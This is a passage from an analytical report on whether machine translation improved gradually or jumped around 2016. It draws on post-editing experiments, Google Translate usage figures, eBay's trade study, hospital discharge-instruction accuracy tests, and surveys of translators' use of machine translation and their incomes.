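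Records from another company, Translated, cover the change from statistical to neural systems. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The freelancers corrected Google's statistical output in 2015 and 2016, then its neural output, and from 2018 increasingly the output of Translated's own neural system. The Next Web (2023) reported that average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to two seconds by January 2023. That is a fall of roughly 7% a year.

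Editing time fell in nearly a straight line, although Translated had expected it to drop each time a major new type of system arrived. The company says this is because translators could choose when to adopt each new system, which spread out its effect. The record is therefore good evidence of how quickly working translators benefited, but weaker evidence about the systems themselves.

The way Translated selected its data could also have hidden a jump. The company left out every sentence that the translator didn't change. In Castilho's experiment, the most visible improvement from neural translation into German was that the number of such sentences tripled. If the same happened at Translated, much of the benefit would have disappeared from the average, which would have covered only the more difficult sentences. The company also left out sentences that took longer than ten seconds a word, and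 these may have been more common with older systems.

The company Translated projected that editing time would fall within several years to one second a word, the time it thinks a translator needs to check a colleague's perfect translation. The Commission's translators took two to three times as long to check output they didn't change. But translators may well check routine commercial texts in major languages faster.

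### Language models of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested how translators' speed depends on the training compute of the language model they use, meaning the amount of calculation that went into training it. Merali used online job platforms to recruit 300 professionals who translate into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated five passages of around 100 words, on subjects from tax policy to fiction, either with one of 13 models or without one. They earned a bonus for each translation that professional graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

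With a model, the average time per passage fell from 601 seconds to 414, a saving of 31%. The average grade rose from 4.5 to 4.7, but not significantly. Only about 22 of the translators worked without a model, so the margin of error on the time saving is wide, from roughly 15% to nearly 50%.

The comparison between models involved many more people. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. Merali estimates that a model with roughly a hundredth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model tested, would provide 55% of Sonnet's benefit. The results show no single size at which models began to help, but Merali fitted a straight line to them, which can't reveal a threshold. The 13 models also covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of compute, and all of them could already translate.

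Merali reports that larger models helped slower translators four times as much as faster ones, with time falling by 21% and 5% for each tenfold increase. This contrast is partly due to how the percentages were calculated. The reductions were about 90 and 21 seconds, and Merali seems to have divided both by the average time for all translators. In Merali's regression results, the slower half took about 595 seconds with a model and the faster half about 232. Divided by those times, the reductions are about 15% and 9%. Slower translators still gained more in percentage terms, as they did at Autodesk, but not four times as much.

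### Did the saving jump in 2016?

The results below compare machine output with working without it. They don't form a trend, because each experiment used different texts, people and tools.

| Experiment | Text and target language | System | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plitt and Masselot | Software, four languages | Statistical | 43% |
| European Commission, 2018 | Official documents, French | Statistical | 12% |
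| European Commission, 2018 | Official documents, Finnish | Neural | 14% |
| Moorkens and colleagues | Novel, Catalan | Statistical | 15% |
| Moorkens and colleagues | Novel, Catalan | Neural | 27% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Banking, French | Neural | 37% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Banking, Italian | Neural | 8% |
| Merali | Short mixed passages, three languages | Language model | 31% |

The largest saving in the table comes from a statistical system in 2010, so the type of text and the language evidently mattered more than the type of system. The wide gap between Dutch and Vietnamese in the DivEMT experiment also suggests that the language mattered more.

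Direct comparisons of neural and statistical output are a better test of what happened in 2016. They found that neural output reduced editing time by 0% to about 13%. If editing time was otherwise falling by 7% a year, as at Translated, the switch was equivalent to at most about two years of ordinary progress, which matches the estimate from the best BLEU scores. This figure is rough because Translated's trend includes the switch and early neural systems improved quickly afterwards. Languages whose output went from unusable to usable could have gained far more, but these experiments mostly covered languages that statistical systems already handled fairly well. For post-editors in those languages, the evidence points to gradual gains.

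The choice of participants and tools affects the size of the saving more than it affects this conclusion. Students translate slowly, so they have more time to save, and they also miss errors that professionals would stop to correct. Experiments often use simple editing programs without a translation memory or glossary, which slows translation from scratch and makes the saving look larger. The saving is smaller when translators use familiar software. At the bank, however, translators had also spent three months correcting the machine's output and knew its typical errors, so they might have saved less time without that experience.

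The need for a person to check every sentence also limits how far the time can fall. At the Commission's rate of two to three seconds a word, checking alone would take 200 to 320 seconds for one of Merali's passages. On Merali's trend, the total time would fall to that range with 100 to 10,000 times the compute of the average model in the experiment. After that, a better model could save much more time only if translators checked faster or stopped reading some of its output.

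## Everyday and commercial use: user counts, sales data and revenue

Most people who use machine translation read a web page, a menu or a product listing without correcting it, so editing speeds can't show when it became useful to them. Usage and sales figures are more relevant, though the companies that publish them choose what to count. Google Translate had more than 500 million users before it switched to neural translation in late 2016. On eBay, US sellers' exports to Latin America rose by at least a tenth after the company improved its phrase-based translations in 2014. Errors are riskier in hospitals, where US rules require a translator to check critical machine-translated text before patients receive it.

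### Google's published counts

Google publishes user numbers irregularly, mostly on anniversaries. The table combines figures from Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), Turovsky's *Ten years of Google Translate* (2016), Google's post for its 20th birthday (2018), and Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026).

| Date | Users | Volume | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 200 million a month, on the website alone | About 1 million books a day | 64 |
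| April 2016 | More than 500 million | More than 100 billion words a day | 103 |
| September 2018 | More than 500 million | More than 143 billion words a day | More than 100 |
| April 2026 | More than 1 billion a month | About 1 trillion words a month | Almost 250 |

The first two rows describe the phrase-based system. Franz Och, who led Google's translation work and wrote the 2012 post, said the system translated in roughly a day what all the world's professional translators produced in a year. Och did not show his calculation, but the claim is believable. If a book has 60,000 to 100,000 words, a million books contain 60 to 100 billion. A professional who translates 2,000 words a day for 250 days produces 500,000 words a year, so Och's comparison implies between 120,000 and 200,000 full-time translators. He concluded that Google Translate was already doing most of the world's translation,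 though he still recommended a human translator for anything nuanced or critical.

The last two volumes in the table conflict. A trillion words a month is about 33 billion a day, less than a quarter of the 143 billion a day given for 2018, although the number of users had roughly doubled. Neither number looks like a misprint. Google compared the 143 billion words to 161,000 copies of Shakespeare's complete works, which gives about 888,000 words a copy, close to the true length. Yao says the trillion words would take 12,000 years to read aloud, which implies about 160 words a minute, a normal speaking speed.

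Google probably counted different things in Yao's total and the earlier ones. Yao's total covers Google Translate, Search, Lens (which translates text seen through a phone's camera) and Circle to Search (which does the same for text on the screen). It doesn't mention the Chrome browser, which translates whole web pages. Och had listed Chrome among the places where people used the service, so the difference could be explained if the earlier totals included it. The 100 billion words a day in 2016 also works out to about 67 words for each of the 1.5 billion daily queries reported a year or so earlier. That average is high for a service whose most common request is "thank you", so the 2016 total may well have included web pages. Whatever the explanation, the volumes can't show whether people translated more or less after 2018.

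### What the user counts show about 2016

The user counts are a little easier to compare. They rose from 200 million in 2012 to 500 million four years later, or about 26% a year. The true rate was lower, because the 2012 figure left out people who used only Chrome, YouTube or the phone apps. Over the next ten years the count rose to a billion, or about 7% a year. In September 2018, nearly two years after the neural launch, Google was still writing "over half a billion". The actual number could have been 600 or 700 million, but Google would probably have mentioned it if its user base had suddenly doubled.

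Volume may have grown slightly faster after the launch. It rose from 100 to 143 billion words a day between April 2016 and September 2018, or about 16% a year. If Och's million books contained 60 to 100 billion words, volume grew between 0% and 14% a year over the previous four years. The two rates could easily be the same, because the starting figure is so vague.

Use also grew for reasons other than quality. In 2012 Google's mobile translation traffic was more than quadrupling each year, which no improvement in the phrase-based system could explain. People were getting smartphones, which are most useful for translation where there is no desktop computer. By April 2016 the app could translate signs through the camera in 28 languages, handle spoken conversations in 32, and translate some text without an internet connection. Google also added 39 languages between 2012 and 2016 and almost 150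 more by 2026. Each new language could bring in people for whom the service had been useless, even if the translations were poor.

Some growth since then has little to do with reading foreign text. According to Yao, about a third of people who use Google Translate on a phone now open it to learn or practice a language. However, user growth was bound to slow once most people who wanted the service had it. A better system might then lead existing users to trust it with longer or more important texts without attracting many new users, and user counts would not show this change.

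Half a billion people were already using raw output before neural systems arrived, so the counts are strong evidence against one version of the threshold hypothesis, in which hardly anyone could use it until then. The counts are much weaker evidence on whether neural translation made the service more valuable to those people. Measuring that would require changing the quality of translation for some people and not for others, then comparing their behavior. eBay came close to doing this in 2014.

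### eBay's new translation system

eBay handled more than $14 billion of trade between countries in 2014. The company has no local sites in Spanish-speaking Latin America, so shoppers there use the American site, with its menus already translated into Spanish. A shopper might search for "ropa femenina". The site translates the query into English, looks for matching listings, and then translates their titles into Spanish. Nobody can check these translations while the shopper waits.

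Until 2014, eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator for both jobs. It then replaced Bing with its own phrase-based system, trained partly on eBay text and with added rules to protect brand names and numbers. Three language experts judged the two systems' translations of the 500 most common queries, and eBay counted a translation as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Bing translated 84.4% of the queries correctly, and the new system 91.4%. For example, Bing had translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system produced "women's clothing".

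Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this change to estimate how much translation quality affects trade. Because sales might have risen anyway, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group that got the new system. For instance, if exports to Latin America had risen by 25% while exports to other countries rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be roughly 15%.

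Their version of the calculation is

log(exports) = *β* × (treated × after) + exchange rate + country + month

"Treated × after" is 1 for a Spanish-speaking Latin American country once the new system is running, and 0 otherwise. The country term absorbs permanent differences, such as Canada always buying more than Peru. The month term absorbs anything that affects all countries at once, such as Christmas. What remains is *β*, the effect of the new system. It came to 0.175 when they compared the six months before and after the change, and 0.209 when they used twelve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these as increases of 17.5% and 20.9% in the number of items sold. (Strictly, a rise of 0.175 in the logarithm is 19%.)

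### Could something else have raised the sales?

The method assumes that, without the new system, exports to the treated countries would have moved in line with exports to the rest. This is reasonable, because they did so in the year before the change. But the new system may also have affected the control countries. If a seller has only one antique coin and a buyer in Mexico gets it, a buyer in Canada can't. Sales to the control countries would then fall because of the new system, and the comparison would exaggerate its effect.

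To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ordinary US exports to the same Latin American countries as a second control group. eBay accounts for only about 1.4% of US exports of the kinds of goods it sells, so it could hardly have affected them. The data were available only in dollars. Measured that way, the increase over six months was 11.8%, compared with 13.1% using the first control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dollar sales rose less than the number of items sold because average prices fell slightly, perhaps as American sellers had to compete harder for the same buyers.

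eBay might also have advertised more in Latin America after the change. But the number of newly registered buyers there did not rise relative to other countries, so the extra sales probably came from people who were already using the site.

The pattern of the increase is also evidence that translation caused it. The table shows the rise in the number of items sold over six months.

| Type of listing or buyer | Rise in exports |
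|---|---|
| Items under $10 | 19.3% |
| Items of $200 or more | 13.4% |
| Varied goods, such as clothing and antiques | 18.7% |
| Standard goods with a product number, such as phones and books | 12.5% |
| Less experienced buyers | 17.6% |
| Buyers who had spent at least $2,500 in the previous year | 11.5% |

Buyers can recognize an iPhone from its model number, but they need to understand the description of a secondhand coat. Each extra word in a listing's title raised the effect by about 1.3 percentage points. The effect was also larger for cheaper items, because working out a garbled title takes about as long for a $5 item as for a $500 one, and few people will bother for $5. ALPAC's break-even formula followed the same logic. A general boom in Latin American demand would not obviously explain why the effect was larger for cheap items and long titles.

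eBay introduced the system elsewhere in the same year. The published paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) estimates that British and Irish exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9%, and exports from English-speaking countries to Russia by 17.1%. The Russian figure is less reliable, because Russia annexed Crimea soon after the January launch and sanctions followed.

### Why the published figure is 10.9%

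The 17.5% figure comes from the 2018 working paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the increase at 10.9% in the version published a year later, but the two figures come from different comparisons and cover different changes.

The working paper compared countries from May 2014, when eBay began using the new system for search queries. eBay extended the system to titles in July, so the 17.5% covers improvements to both. The main analysis in the published version compared listings with longer and shorter titles, before and after eBay switched titles to the new system. If translation was responsible, listings with longer titles should have gained more, and they did. Dizikes, in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, reports a gain of 1.06% for each additional word. At that rate, a title of about ten words would produce a gain of 10.9%, which is presumably how the overall figure was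 calculated.

The comparison by title length can't capture much of the benefit from better queries, because a query is translated equally well whatever the length of the titles it finds. Its advantage is that a boom or a recession in Mexico would affect long and short titles alike. The 17.5% remains in the appendix as a supplementary result, with an explanation that it includes both changes.

Better query translation could explain the gap between the figures. A 10.9% increase becomes 17.5% if sales rise by about another 6%. If shoppers with mistranslated queries had bought nothing, and everybody else had bought at the same rate, raising the share of correct queries from 84.4% to 91.4% would have increased sales by about 8%. The real effect should be somewhat smaller, because some people would have rephrased a failed search. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the two versions don't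 contradict each other.

### What the eBay result means for the two hypotheses

The result supports the gradual hypothesis in one way. Shoppers were already acting on phrase-based translations in 2014, more than two years before Google's neural launch, and they benefited considerably from a moderate improvement in quality.

The eBay result also supports the threshold hypothesis, because it shows how strongly use can respond to quality. If seven more correct queries in every hundred can raise trade by 17.5%, the larger improvement of 2016 could have caused a larger jump. Trade on eBay rose suddenly because eBay replaced one system with another on a particular date, as Google did later, but the new system's advantage over Bing may have built up over years.

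The differences between listings fit the gradual hypothesis better. Experienced buyers and people looking for phones had less to gain, probably because many of them could already manage with Bing's translations. Better translation led to some purchases of cheap or unusual items that had not been worth the trouble before. Because purchases require such different levels of translation quality, each improvement should lead to a few more, as in the version of Infante's model where jobs differ widely in how much an error matters.

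There was also limited room for better query translation to raise exports further, because only 8.6% of the common queries were still wrong after the change. If fixing those had the same effect per query as fixing the others, perfect translation would have raised exports by roughly another fifth. That would be valuable to eBay, but far less than a several-fold increase. Longer texts, such as full product descriptions, may have had more room to improve.

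Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing too far from the study. eBay could replace the translations without changing anything else about its business, so it benefited immediately. Most organizations would have to change how they work before they gained much from a better system. A bad translation on eBay also does little damage, since the shopper can look at the photograph or decide not to buy.

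### Hospital instructions

Patients leaving a hospital usually get written instructions about medicines, wound care and when to come back. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested machine translation on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and a Microsoft neural system both translated the sections, and other professionals scored the translations without knowing which were which.

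The table shows how often a translation contained a clinically impactful error, meaning one that could delay care, make it worse or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
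| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Some of the errors are alarming. One translation used "test tube" for feeding tube in an instruction to parents to check that the tube was in the right place before each feed. Another left out the instruction to take rescue medication. A third listed "changes in poetry" instead of "changes in sensation" among the things to expect after surgery.

More than half of the professional Chinese translations contained at least one error that could affect care. In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made such errors in ten sections. But the machine's errors were spread across eight sets of instructions and the professionals' across four, so twice as many families would have received a faulty set from the machine. With only 34 sets, this difference could easily be due to chance.

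The hospital had chosen a neural system over a large language model after a small trial, partly because its staff feared that a language model might invent content. Newer systems would probably do better. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot, but none in that of ChatGPT-4. This is encouraging, but twelve translations can't rule out a failure rate as high as one in five. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot study of translations by Claude Sonnet, reviewers found the translations clinically acceptable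 but flagged one case because of regional differences in vocabulary.

The gap in translation quality between languages predates neural translation. In 2016, before Google switched to neural translation, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* found that a human translator did not do significantly better than Google in Spanish but did much better in Chinese. Google got simple sentences such as "Stop smoking" completely right in both languages and made more mistakes as the English got harder. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers judge Google's translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. According to a summary by Wu, Mackey and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

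These tests used different texts and scoring, so they can't show how much the error rate fell. But they make it unlikely that medical translation became usable all at once with neural systems in 2016. Machine translation of simple Spanish text was already close to professional quality, while translation into Somali was still unusable in 2025.

### Rules that require a human check

As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires US healthcare providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review some machine translations. They must do this when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

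An earlier version of the rule, as quoted by Slator, similarly required a qualified translator to check the output for accuracy and edit it as needed. Slator thought it was among the first legislation to deal with post-editing. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out that the current regulations don't prohibit machine translation. They make post-editing the legal minimum for important text.

Better translation alone can't remove this requirement. Unlike Infante's firm, an American hospital has to keep paying for a translator even if the machine makes no more mistakes than a professional, as seems to be nearly the case for Spanish. If the government relaxed the rule, unchecked use could rise abruptly in thousands of hospitals, perhaps years after machine translation became good enough to justify it.

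Professional translation of a hospital document usually takes several days, and even an urgent job can take an hour and a half to two hours, by which time the patient may have gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. Taira and colleagues report that many hospitals have no arrangement for written translation, so emergency staff resort to Google Translate.

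Without an unchecked translation, many patients would get a page of English. A Spanish translation with an error in one of 14 sections is probably better than that, particularly if a nurse also explains the instructions through an interpreter. A Somali translation with errors in nine out of ten sections could easily be worse, because a family might follow the wrong instructions. A rule that treats all languages alike is too strict for Spanish but necessary for Somali, though it is easier to enforce than one that depends on each system's latest error rate.

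Hospitals are also beginning to test machine translation for conversations. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a trial of live translation in ten languages at an Australian hospital network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. A doctor can rephrase a question if the patient looks confused, which isn't possible with a leaflet, but nobody can review a live translation before the patient hears it.

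### Revenue and Christiano's guess

Companies sell machine translation as well as giving it away. DeepL, based in Cologne, is one of the best-known specialists. eToro's *DeepL IPO could mark the start of phase three of the AI* puts DeepL's revenue at $185 million in 2024. That figure calls for some caution, because eToro is an investment platform with an interest in attracting people to new shares. DeepL (2025) said it had more than 200,000 business customers, which would mean average revenue of at most about $900 a year from each.

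In 2021, Christiano guessed that the whole field earned $100 million a year and that annual growth was closer to doubling than to tenfold. Doubling each year would have brought revenue to $800 million in 2024, and tenfold growth would have brought it to $100 billion. DeepL alone earned almost twice his 2021 estimate in 2024, so either the field grew quickly or, as may well be the case, his estimate was too low.

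DeepL's revenue would be about 23% of an $800 million market, which is plausible for a leading specialist when Microsoft and others also sell translation, but less than 0.2% of a $100 billion market. Tenfold annual revenue growth therefore looks very unlikely, and Christiano was probably right to reject it. It is much harder to tell whether doubling was a good forecast, because one year's revenue from one company doesn't give a growth rate.

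Investors' valuations have been a poor substitute for sales figures. SiliconANGLE's *AI translation startup DeepL reportedly weighing $5B IPO* (2025) reports that a funding round had valued DeepL at $2 billion and that the company was considering a stock market listing at up to $5 billion. SiliconANGLE thought the higher valuation hinted at rapid revenue growth. Less than a year later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026), DeepL had cut a quarter of its jobs and was focusing more on business customers as it tried to compete with large American companies. The job cuts don't show that demand had fallen, since a company can cut jobs while its sales rise, but they fit Yudkowsky's doubts about how profitable translation could be.

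Revenue is a small part of what machine translation is worth. If each of Google's billion monthly users valued the service at only ten cents a month, it would be worth $1.2 billion a year to them, more than six times DeepL's revenue, and none of that would appear as translation sales. eBay didn't charge for its translations either, but sellers found more buyers, shoppers found what they were looking for at slightly lower prices, and eBay gained extra trade. Machine translation can therefore quickly become more useful even if revenue from it grows slowly.

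## Surveys and employment data on translators

Professional translators took decades to adopt machine translation. By 2024 European agencies were using it in half of their projects, and much of the increase was recent. Freelancers' incomes fell most clearly in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Google Translate had already somewhat reduced work for translators on online job platforms.

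### Users in the early 1990s

In 1993 the International Association for Machine Translation surveyed users and got 38 responses. In *MT Users and Usage*, Brace, Vasconcellos and Miller (1995) report an estimate from the survey that machines translated 380 million words worldwide, perhaps less than 1% of all translation. They admit that a much larger sample would be needed to confirm the figure, but it is believable. If 380 million words were 1% of the total, the world's translators produced 38 billion words a year, which would take 76,000 people translating 500,000 words each. Och's comparison for 2012 implied 120,000 to 200,000 full-time translators. By 2016 Google Translate was processing 380 million words every five or six minutes.

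Translation software became much cheaper in the early 1990s. A 1991 market report had predicted that by 2000 the average system would cost $150,000 and worldwide sales would reach 400 a year. By the end of 1994, a single product line priced at $59 had sold 400,000 copies. Professional use grew little. Brace and colleagues found that the Americas had hardly more large-scale users in 1995 than in 1993, and most of these users produced technical manuals. In Europe, they had the impression that more organizations had given up the expensive systems than were still using them. They saw no sign that machines were displacing skilled translators, because the cheap programs mostly met a "latent demand" for translations that nobody would otherwise have made.

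### Adoption since 2014

The best repeated survey is the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), which industry associations, universities and the European Commission run each year. The table also includes a 2014 survey by the industry group TAUS. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites both the TAUS survey and the 2023 edition of ELIS. The other figures come from ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* and *European Language Industry Survey 2025*.

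| Survey | Measure | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| TAUS 2014 | Respondents who used it at all | 39% |
| ELIS 2023 | Share of professional translation | Over 30% |
| ELIS 2024 | Share of agencies' projects (257 agencies) | 40% |
| ELIS 2025 | Share of agencies' projects (179 agencies) | 50% |
| ELIS 2024 | Share of freelancers' work (919 freelancers) | 55% |
| ELIS 2025 | Share of freelancers' work (654 freelancers) | 54% |

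The apparent dip after 2014 doesn't show that use fell, because the TAUS figure measures how many respondents used machine translation, while the ELIS figures measure how much work it was used for. Nearly two-fifths of the TAUS respondents were already using machine translation two years before Google's neural launch. Agencies' use grew by about ten percentage points a year between the 2023 and 2025 ELIS editions. Growth must have been slower before that, because at the same rate use would have been zero in about 2019. The surveys are too far apart to show whether growth sped up soon after 2016 or only when language models arrived.

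The proportion of agencies that had machine translation stopped growing in the 2025 edition, so the increase in use came from agencies using it for more of their projects, as the gradual hypothesis predicts. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* also says that statistical systems were good enough for everyday professional use in some language pairs, but that others weren't served well enough until neural systems arrived.

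More recent reports show even higher use. ATC (2026), the British agencies' association, found that almost every language company it interviewed was using AI, though to very different extents. In China, according to an industry report quoted in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), companies delivered nearly 30% of translation tasks by technology alone, about 40% as post-edited machine translation, and about 30% by other methods.

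### Who answers the surveys

ELIS mostly reaches freelancers and small agencies. In the 2025 edition, 88% of the agencies had revenue below €5 million, and 152 of the 654 freelancers were French. ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions and depend partly on the general mood. It also warns that larger international agencies were suffering less than the survey's respondents.

Survey respondents also change from year to year, which may explain why freelancers' total use of machine translation stayed level in the 2025 edition while their voluntary use rose sharply. People who have already left the profession rarely respond, so surveys probably miss some of the worst outcomes, but translators who feel threatened may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI.

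### How much of the work is post-editing

Post-editing brought in 27% of agencies' revenue in the 2025 European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), up from 20% a year earlier. Ordinary human translation also rose, from 32% to 37%, because other services' share shrank. As a share of revenue from these two services alone, post-editing grew much less, from 38% to 42%.

Freelancers do less post-editing. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) compares its own survey with several European ones. In France in 2022, 57% of translators refused post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid, and it made up about 20% of the work of those who accepted it. That is roughly 9% of all respondents' work, six years after neural translation arrived. In a British survey published in 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of respondents' work, though nearly a fifth said it was more than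 half of theirs. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they are poor evidence of a trend, but neither figure suggests that post-editing took over freelance work soon after 2016.

Freelancers also use machine translation without being asked to. In the 2025 edition of ELIS, clients supplied a machine draft for 24% of freelancers' projects, the same as the year before. The share of freelancers who chose to use machine translation themselves rose from 58% to 69%, and the share who did so for at least half of their projects rose from 16% to 29%. A translator who does this at the normal rate keeps the benefit of any time saved, whereas clients who supply a draft usually ask for a discount.

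### What post-editing pays

In a survey by the agency GTS Translation, freelancers who gave a discount for post-editing most often took 10% to 30% off their normal rate, and some took off as much as 50%. Whether this is a pay cut depends on how much time the draft saves. A translator's hourly earnings change by the factor

(1 − discount) / (1 − share of time saved)

so they stay the same when the discount equals the time saved. The table applies this to three savings from the editing experiments.

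| Time saved | 10% discount | 30% discount | 50% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (European Commission, French) | +2% | −20% | −43% |
| 31% (Merali) | +30% | +1% | −28% |
| 43% (Plitt and Masselot) | +58% | +23% | −12% |

A 30% discount is fair for a text like Merali's, but on one like the Commission's it cuts a translator's hourly pay by a fifth. At 50%, hourly pay falls in all three cases. A discount agreed in advance can't reflect the quality of each draft, so the translator bears the risk of a bad one. This helps explain why many of GTS Translation's respondents resisted giving any discount, even though two-thirds called machine output acceptable but in need of significant work.

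Even if a discount fairly reflects the time saved, a translator will earn less without enough extra work. A translator who saves 31% of the time on each job has to find 45% more words to fill the same week.

Some of the lowest rates are in China. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) includes interviews with four translators there. Agencies have been cutting rates since 2024 and often supply an AI draft to correct. The cheapest jobs commonly pay 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters. Ordinary translation pays 150 to 200 yuan, so an editor on those jobs would have to work about five times as fast to earn as much. The article also cites earlier rates of 350 to 500 yuan, but those were for high-end work in 2017, so the comparison exaggerates the fall.

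Translators complain about more than pay. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) compares post-editing to piecework. Translators who were once responsible for a whole text now receive disconnected pieces, and clients treat the machine's version as nearly finished. Yet the translators in the study found uses for generative AI. They seem to object less to the technology than to losing control over when and how to use it, which would also explain why voluntary use is growing. In the British survey, people who did more post-editing felt their pay was less fair and the job suited them less. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) similarly describes online platforms that impose badly paid post-editing on translators.

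Agencies also reported falling prices and profits in the 2025 edition of ELIS, but their gross margin on translation held steady at 38%. If an agency's price for a job falls by 10% and its margin doesn't change, its spending on producing the translation must also fall by 10%. Agencies outsource about 60% of their business, so freelancers probably bore much of the cut. However, the agencies surveyed expected the rates they pay to remain fairly stable in 2025, and ELIS Research suspects that the hardest bargaining happens at large agencies, few of which took part.

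### Incomes before and after ChatGPT

Each January or so, ELIS asks freelancers whether they earned enough from their work. The table shows how many said yes.

| Edition | Mainly covers | Freelancers who earned enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2022 | 66% |
| 2024 | 2023 | 58% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 57% |

Most of the fall happened in 2023. Several hundred freelancers answered each year, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of eight points, though a change in who answered might. That year was also the first in which most agencies and freelancers reported declines in both activity and prices.

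The timing fits the arrival of language models, but some European economies were also weak in 2023, and a strike in Hollywood reduced the demand for subtitles. ELIS found generative AI in only 17% of freelancers' work that year, although their clients may have been using it more. Translators were already complaining about low pay before 2023. Bowker and Rodrigues report that 38% of translators in the French survey of 2022 were dissatisfied with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work.

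Results for 2024 vary with the group surveyed. Half of the agencies in ELIS said their revenue had fallen, by an average of 19%, and 18% said it had risen, by an average of 16%. If revenue at the rest didn't change, the average agency lost between 6% and 7%. Members of the Belgian translators' association did better. CBTI's *Enquête sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies sur les métiers de la traduction* (2025) found that turnover rose for roughly a third of its 114 respondents, fell for a third and was stable for a third.

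In a Quebec survey at the end of 2025, 29% of translators said they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 18% were undecided. Only 197 of the about 2,750 people who received the survey answered that question, so these percentages may be some way off for the whole profession. But the most common feeling about AI was mixed, at 44%, and more translators were positive than negative. Bowker and Rodrigues note that European translators reported falling volumes of work in the 2026 edition of ELIS as well, though business in entertainment, arts and culture had picked up.

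### Studies of online job platforms

Surveys can't separate the effect of machine translation from that of a weak economy. Studies of freelance platforms can separate them better because they have records of individual jobs and can compare translators with other freelancers.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) compares translators with construction designers on one platform, before and after the release of ChatGPT. It matches workers with similar characteristics across the two groups, which leaves 2,276 people, and then uses the same difference-in-differences method as the eBay study. The number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by 9.0%. Translation's share of all the jobs they accepted also fell, by 5.7 percentage points, so some translators were apparently turning to other work.

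Jobs per translator can fall even when demand doesn't. ChatGPT may also have helped new people offer translations, spreading the same number of jobs among more competitors. Work in construction design may have fluctuated for its own reasons at the time. Platforms also probably attract a larger share of short, general texts than the profession as a whole, and those are the easiest to translate by machine.

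The earlier evidence comes from Google Translate, which reached language pairs at different times. In a study described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Yilmaz and colleagues compared pairs before and after the service arrived and found that transactions for ordinary translations fell by 13% to 20%. The rollout was presumably that of the neural system, which began with a few languages in 2016. If so, neural translation reduced platform translators' work at least as much as ChatGPT did later, although the two studies measured different things.

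This is the best employment evidence for a jump around 2016, but it covers a part of the market where clients are most likely to accept unedited machine translation, and a drop of a fifth is far from a collapse. These studies may differ from the ELIS figures partly because errors matter more in some jobs than in others. Someone who posts a small job online can often manage with Google Translate, but a company with a contract to translate may have kept paying a professional for years.

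### Does cheaper translation create more work?

Infante makes the optimistic argument for books that when translation gets cheaper, customers may order so much more that translators stay busy as editors. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly, because the tools had limitations and demographic trends were increasing the need for translation. The forecast predates ChatGPT, so although it was a reasonable expectation then, it doesn't show what happened to employment.

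Companies that sell translation still make a similar case. RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025* cites a finding that 84% of language service companies had clients ask for people to review and improve AI-generated content. Slator's article of the same title acknowledges that 43% of freelancers and agencies had received fewer requests, but argues that demand did not shrink. The 84% counts companies with at least one such request, so the total amount of human work could still have fallen a lot.

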